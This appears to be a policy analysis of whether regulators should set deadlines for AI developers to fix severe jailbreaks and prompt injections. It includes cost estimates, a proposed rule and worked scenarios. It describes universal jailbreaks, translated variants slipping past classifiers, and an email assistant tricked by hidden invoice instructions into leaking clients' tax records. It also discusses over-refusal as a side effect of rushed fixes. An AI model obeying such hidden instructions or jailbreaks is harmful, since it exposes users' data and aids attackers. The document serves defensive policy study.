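None of this shows that a jailbreak has yet made a terrorist attack worse. Even Sexton (2026), whose memo *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory testing of models before release, accepts that catastrophic harm is still theoretical. Much of the documented misuse also did not require a jailbreak.

Sexton adds, however, that the dangerous capabilities already exist, especially for cyberattacks. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to take effect before one happens, and CISA lists software flaws without requiring proof of damage. The claim that these capabilities exist is well supported for cyberattacks, but for weapons of mass destruction it rests mainly on expert judgement. Neither kind of evidence justifies a deadline for minor jailbreaks.

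### Whether developers can reduce the harm

A retrained classifier can often block a technique and most of its variants, and two of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard resisted all the common attacks FAR.AI tried. But skilled attackers can still find universal jailbreaks. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report another that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted FAR.AI's common attacks, to help with cyberattacks.

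Another objection to a mandated deadline is that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a mathematical proof of this in June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber.

Like the other impossibility results, Vassilev's proof rules out a deadline for making a model immune to jailbreaks but not one for blocking a known technique. Hayum accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle but argues that good defences can make successful attacks rare.

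Developers can stop particular jailbreaks, but how much harm this prevents is less certain, because an attacker may find another jailbreak or use another model.

### Why developers might act too slowly

When a gang uses a jailbreak to write ransomware, the victims may never have dealt with the model's developer. Fixing the jailbreak takes up the developer's staff time and annoys its customers with extra refusals. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and companies usually spend too little on preventing harm they don't suffer themselves.

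Some developers seem to neglect easy precautions. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have discovered this by trying a published prompt before release. Piao and colleagues describe an older case in which researchers reported an attack on several companies' commercial language models, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

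Developers also have a reason to play down a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting a universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

An economist might prefer liability to a deadline. If victims could sue the developer, the developer would have to weigh their losses, and nobody would need to set a deadline. But victims rarely know which model an attacker used, and developers may lobby for protection from liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its support.

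The main objection to this premise is that developers already have good reasons to hurry, including protecting their reputations and avoiding a suspension like Fable 5's. Anthropic (2026) has even proposed legal duties for developers in its *Advanced AI Framework*, including tests for catastrophic risks and continuing disclosure of incidents. The evidence that developers are slow comes from a few cases, most of which showed no sign of an attack.

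But these pressures don't affect all developers equally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that risk assessment grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranged from C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to D- for SpaceXAI. A deadline would have the greatest effect on developers whose current safety practices are weakest.

Anthropic also expects other companies to work quickly. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a 30-day limit for high-severity and critical flaws that Anthropic finds in their software, and a 45-day limit for the rest. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, the policy applies to reports from 1 January 2027 and doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. The same limits might be unfair for jailbreaks, which can be harder to fix than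 ordinary flaws, but Anthropic has given no date for finishing fixes to jailbreaks of its own models.

### Whether a deadline would be worth its cost

Software vendors nearly always met Project Zero's deadlines, but there is little evidence about whether AI developers would do the same. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It also found that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

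Legal deadlines probably make developers act, though perhaps only as far as the rule requires. If a rule required "appropriate action" within 14 days, a developer could comply by doing very little. A rule that required a test result would be harder to get around.

Whether the cost is acceptable depends on the jailbreak. A rough estimate of the harm that a deadline prevents is:

*harm per day × days saved × share of the harm that attackers could not do with another model*

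Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak causes $200,000 of damage a day, the deadline makes the developer fix it 20 days sooner, and attackers could do half of the damage with other models. The deadline would then prevent $2 million of damage. Suppose also that the hurried classifier wrongly blocks an extra 10,000 harmless requests a day for 30 days, until the developer refines it. The deadline is worthwhile if each of those 300,000 blocks costs the user less than about $6.67. If attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models, the break-even cost falls to about $1.33.

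Many wrong blocks do little harm. While researching his article on jailbreak scoring, Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent papers on jailbreaks, and the classifier passed him to Claude Opus 4.8. The same delay could do much more harm to a security team investigating a break-in. A short deadline is therefore easier to justify for a severe jailbreak of a leading model than for a minor one that attackers could easily do without.

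### The case against a deadline

The first difficulty for a regulator is deciding what to list, since a single jailbreak can take countless wordings.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how narrow a workable category might be. It treats a weakness as a security vulnerability only if the weakness is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards qualify, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce calls most of the rest "behavioral flaws".

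Legal definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still has no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

A deadline doesn't have to cover every jailbreak, though, and Transluce's policy suggests that a regulator could list only the worst. Each entry could contain a description of the technique and a set of test prompts, so that a small change of wording wouldn't create a new case. But the regulator could not copy the policy's condition that a feasible fix must exist, because a developer could then escape the deadline by saying that it didn't know how to fix the jailbreak.

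### Narrow blocks and excessive refusals

A developer with two weeks to stop a jailbreak has two quick options. It can block the reported wording, which leaves variants working, or refuse nearly every request on the subject. Hayum, of CNAS, writes that developers who try to resist the most powerful attacks often have to overcorrect and block harmless requests too.

Excessive refusals in cybersecurity can help attackers, because a classifier that stops honest programmers from finding flaws in their own software leaves more flaws for criminals to exploit. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly, and notes that the US government has long taken the same view.

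Testing unseen variants and harmless requests would discourage both shortcuts. Gray Swan already keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in models' training data. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals survive common attack techniques. The regulator would also need to test harmless requests from the profession most likely to suffer, because an average can hide the effect on one group.

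### Less detection and fewer reports

If the deadline starts when a developer finds misuse, the developer has a reason to look less carefully. Accepting outside evidence of misuse and allowing extra time for self-reported jailbreaks would reduce that incentive.

A mandated deadline could also lead to fewer reports from outsiders. If each report created a legal duty, developers might make their confidentiality agreements stricter, and these agreements already put some researchers off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most of the reaction on the forum Hacker News was critical. Users complained that participants would have to stay silent and could not appeal if OpenAI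 rejected their findings.

A mandate would have to override any agreement that stops a researcher from telling the regulator or another affected developer. It should also protect researchers from punishment for testing in good faith, since looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues call this protection essential. With both provisions, a mandate might increase the number of outside reports, but developers would still have little reason to look hard for misuse that nobody else could see.

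### Attackers who change models

Attackers who lose access to one model can try another. The full title of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ends with the claim that frontier AI "is only as safe as its weakest model". *Security Stress Test* found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, in subjects that included chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Attackers can also download an open-weight model, and no deadline can force a fix to the downloaded copy.

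Attackers who switch models may end up with a less capable one. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. This is old evidence about one model, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that gpt-oss was safe to release. But it shows that an attacker can't always replace a leading hosted model with an open-weight one.

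The objection that attackers can switch to another model is decisive only for some jailbreaks. A deadline achieves almost nothing if attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model. If only a few hosted models can give that help, a deadline that applies to all of their developers could make a real difference. A rule that covered only the most careful developers would achieve much less, because attackers would switch to other developers' models.

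### Fixed dates and other kinds of rule

The patch usually exists already when CISA sets a deadline for an agency, but when someone reports a jailbreak, nobody knows whether the developer will need a day or several months to fix it. Any fixed deadline will be too generous in some cases and impossible to meet in others.

Hayum prefers a response that becomes stronger and faster as the risk rises. The options in his CNAS paper range from blocking the technique, to wider repairs to the safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. The government could also help protect the computer systems that attackers are likely to target. This approach suits jailbreaks better than a single date, but a developer would not know in advance how long it had to respond. A published deadline with clear grounds for an extension would be more predictable.

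Another option is to check models at set times instead of after an attack. Sexton wants the government to decide whether a model is safe before its release. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and compliance checks twice a year and let the government order a halt, according to Forkast. Such checks could enforce a general standard, but they are too infrequent for a jailbreak already in use. If attackers discovered a technique the day after one check, it could work for nearly six months before the next.

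All these rules need competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for CAISI to evaluate models before release and noted that developers could release them anyway if CAISI didn't finish in time. The requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to do the evaluations. A deadline for jailbreaks would have the same problem if developers finished their fixes on time and then waited weeks for a test.

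### What a deadline could require

The table compares six duties that a rule could impose. The details are this analysis's suggestions.

| Duty | Trigger | Who is bound | Grounds for extension | Who verifies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a report | A credible report arrives | The developer or deployer that receives it | None | A clearinghouse, from its records | Small fine and public naming |
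| Put a first mitigation in place | Evidence that an attacker has succeeded | Whoever controls the affected safeguard or tool | The mitigation would interrupt an essential service | The regulator, from logs and settings | Daily fine |
| Show a tested fall in attack success | Evidence that an attacker has succeeded, and a severe rating | The developer of a hosted model, or the company that hosts an open-weight one | The fix needs a new kind of defence, and a temporary restriction stays in place | An independent laboratory with private test prompts | Daily fine, then restrictions on the feature |
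| Notify deployers | The developer confirms that the attack works | The developer | Police ask for a short delay | The regulator, by asking some deployers | Fine |
| Disclose the case | The fix passes its test, or an embargo ends | The developer | Other developers are still fixing the same flaw | Anyone who reads the notice | The clearinghouse publishes instead |
| Switch off the feature | Severe harm continues and nothing else has worked | The developer or deployer | Hospitals or similar users need time to replace it | The regulator, by trying to use the feature | Court order and large fines |

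Acknowledging a report takes almost no effort and would help researchers who now get no answer, but it protects nobody until someone acts on the report. Notifying the government has the same limit. Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a bill that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* notes that the draft has no stated penalty. The bill also wouldn't set a deadline for fixing anything.

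A first mitigation is quick but easy to fake, since a developer could ban one account and say it had acted. A drop in the attack's success rate, confirmed by testing, is much better evidence of protection, but it takes longer and requires a laboratory that both sides trust. Notifying deployers matters most for prompt injection, because they can often limit the damage themselves.

Disclosure lets outsiders see whether a developer is slow, but doesn't by itself stop an attack. Switching off a feature nearly always stops the attack, but it disrupts honest users the most. A sensible rule would probably require a quick mitigation and notice to deployers first, then a test result, and keep the power to switch off a feature as a last resort.

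### A rule to try out

The following rule uses CISA's three-day and 14-day windows. It applies when a company receives credible evidence, from its own logs or from anyone else, that an attacker has succeeded with a severe jailbreak or prompt injection. An attack is severe if it gives substantial new help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, or exposes private data.

1. Within 24 hours, the company acknowledges the evidence.
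2. Within three days, it puts a first mitigation in place and warns the deployers or customers affected.
3. Within 14 days, it passes an independent laboratory's test.

To test a jailbreak fix, the laboratory makes 1,000 attempts with the reported technique and private variants, and no more than four may succeed. If the attempts are independent, a pass gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.2%, the developer would pass about 95% of the time. The share of harmless requests that are blocked must also rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

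For a prompt injection, ordinary code must prevent the theft even if the model obeys the attacker.

The regulator can allow another 30 days if the company needs a new kind of defence and keeps a temporary restriction in place. A company that misses the deadline pays a daily fine, and the regulator can order it to switch off the affected feature.

### Criminals using a hosted model

A gang uses a jailbreak of a leading hosted model to write programs that steal bank passwords. On Monday 1 March 2027, a security company finds the gang's prompts on an abandoned server and sends them to the model's developer.

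The developer replies the next day. By Thursday 4 March it has banned the gang's accounts, blocked the known wording and warned its deployers. It retrains its classifier and submits it for testing on 15 March, but 31 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, most of them in translation. A second version stops the translated attempts but blocks too many requests from people analysing malware, which is ordinary defensive work. A third version lets only three attempts through and passes on 22 March, and the developer pays seven days of fines.

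The rule works fairly well here. The gang's technique used to succeed in 60% of attempts, so the gang needed fewer than two tries on average. It now needs more than 300 and will probably lose several accounts. The test also exposed one block that was too narrow and another that was excessive.

But the gang had been using the jailbreak since January, and the rule did not prevent those weeks of use. The gang can also switch to a weaker model or split its next program into harmless-looking pieces. If it splits the work, there may be no single technique for the laboratory to test, and so nothing for the deadline to apply to.

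### An email assistant that leaks data

A small software company sells accountants an email assistant built on another company's hosted model. An attacker sends several firms an invoice with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards their clients' tax records to him. One accountant notices a strange message in her sent mail and reports it.

The rule binds the software company rather than the model's developer, because the company controls the assistant's permissions. Within three days the company turns off the assistant's ability to send email and warns its customers. Within 14 days it releases an update that lets the assistant send messages only to addresses the accountant has approved. The laboratory assumes the model will follow any hidden instruction when it checks the code, so it doesn't need to measure a success rate.

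This is the easiest of the three cases because the victim had a reason to report the attack, one company could repair the product, and an inspector could check the repair. The accountants lose a useful feature for up to 11 days, but protecting their clients' records justifies that.

The rule doesn't recover the stolen records, and unlike CISA's forensic triage, it doesn't require the company to look for other victims. An attacker who is also a client may already have an approved address. Other companies may sell assistants with the same weakness, and the software company has no way of knowing who they are. The rule would work better if the company also had to report the weakness to the model's developer, who could warn its other customers.

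### An open-weight model on an attacker's computer

An extremist group downloads an open-weight model and uses a public jailbreak to get advice on a chemical weapon. The police arrest one member, find the conversations on his computer and tell the developer. Without the arrest, probably nobody outside the group would have known.

The developer acknowledges the evidence within a day. Within three days it publishes a warning and an updated classifier, and contacts the cloud companies that offer the model. Those companies install the classifier and pass the laboratory's test within 14 days. The model is then harder to misuse through their services.

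The rest of the group still has its copy. It has no reason to install the classifier, and could train away the model's refusals so that it didn't need a jailbreak. The developer could not comply with a rule that required a lower success rate on every copy. If the rule covered only the cloud companies, they could all comply while the group kept misusing its copy.

A regulator would have to act before anyone can download an open-weight model. It could require the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and compare the result with what attackers already have. If the model adds little, a later jailbreak will add little too, but if it adds a lot, the regulator would need to stop the release.
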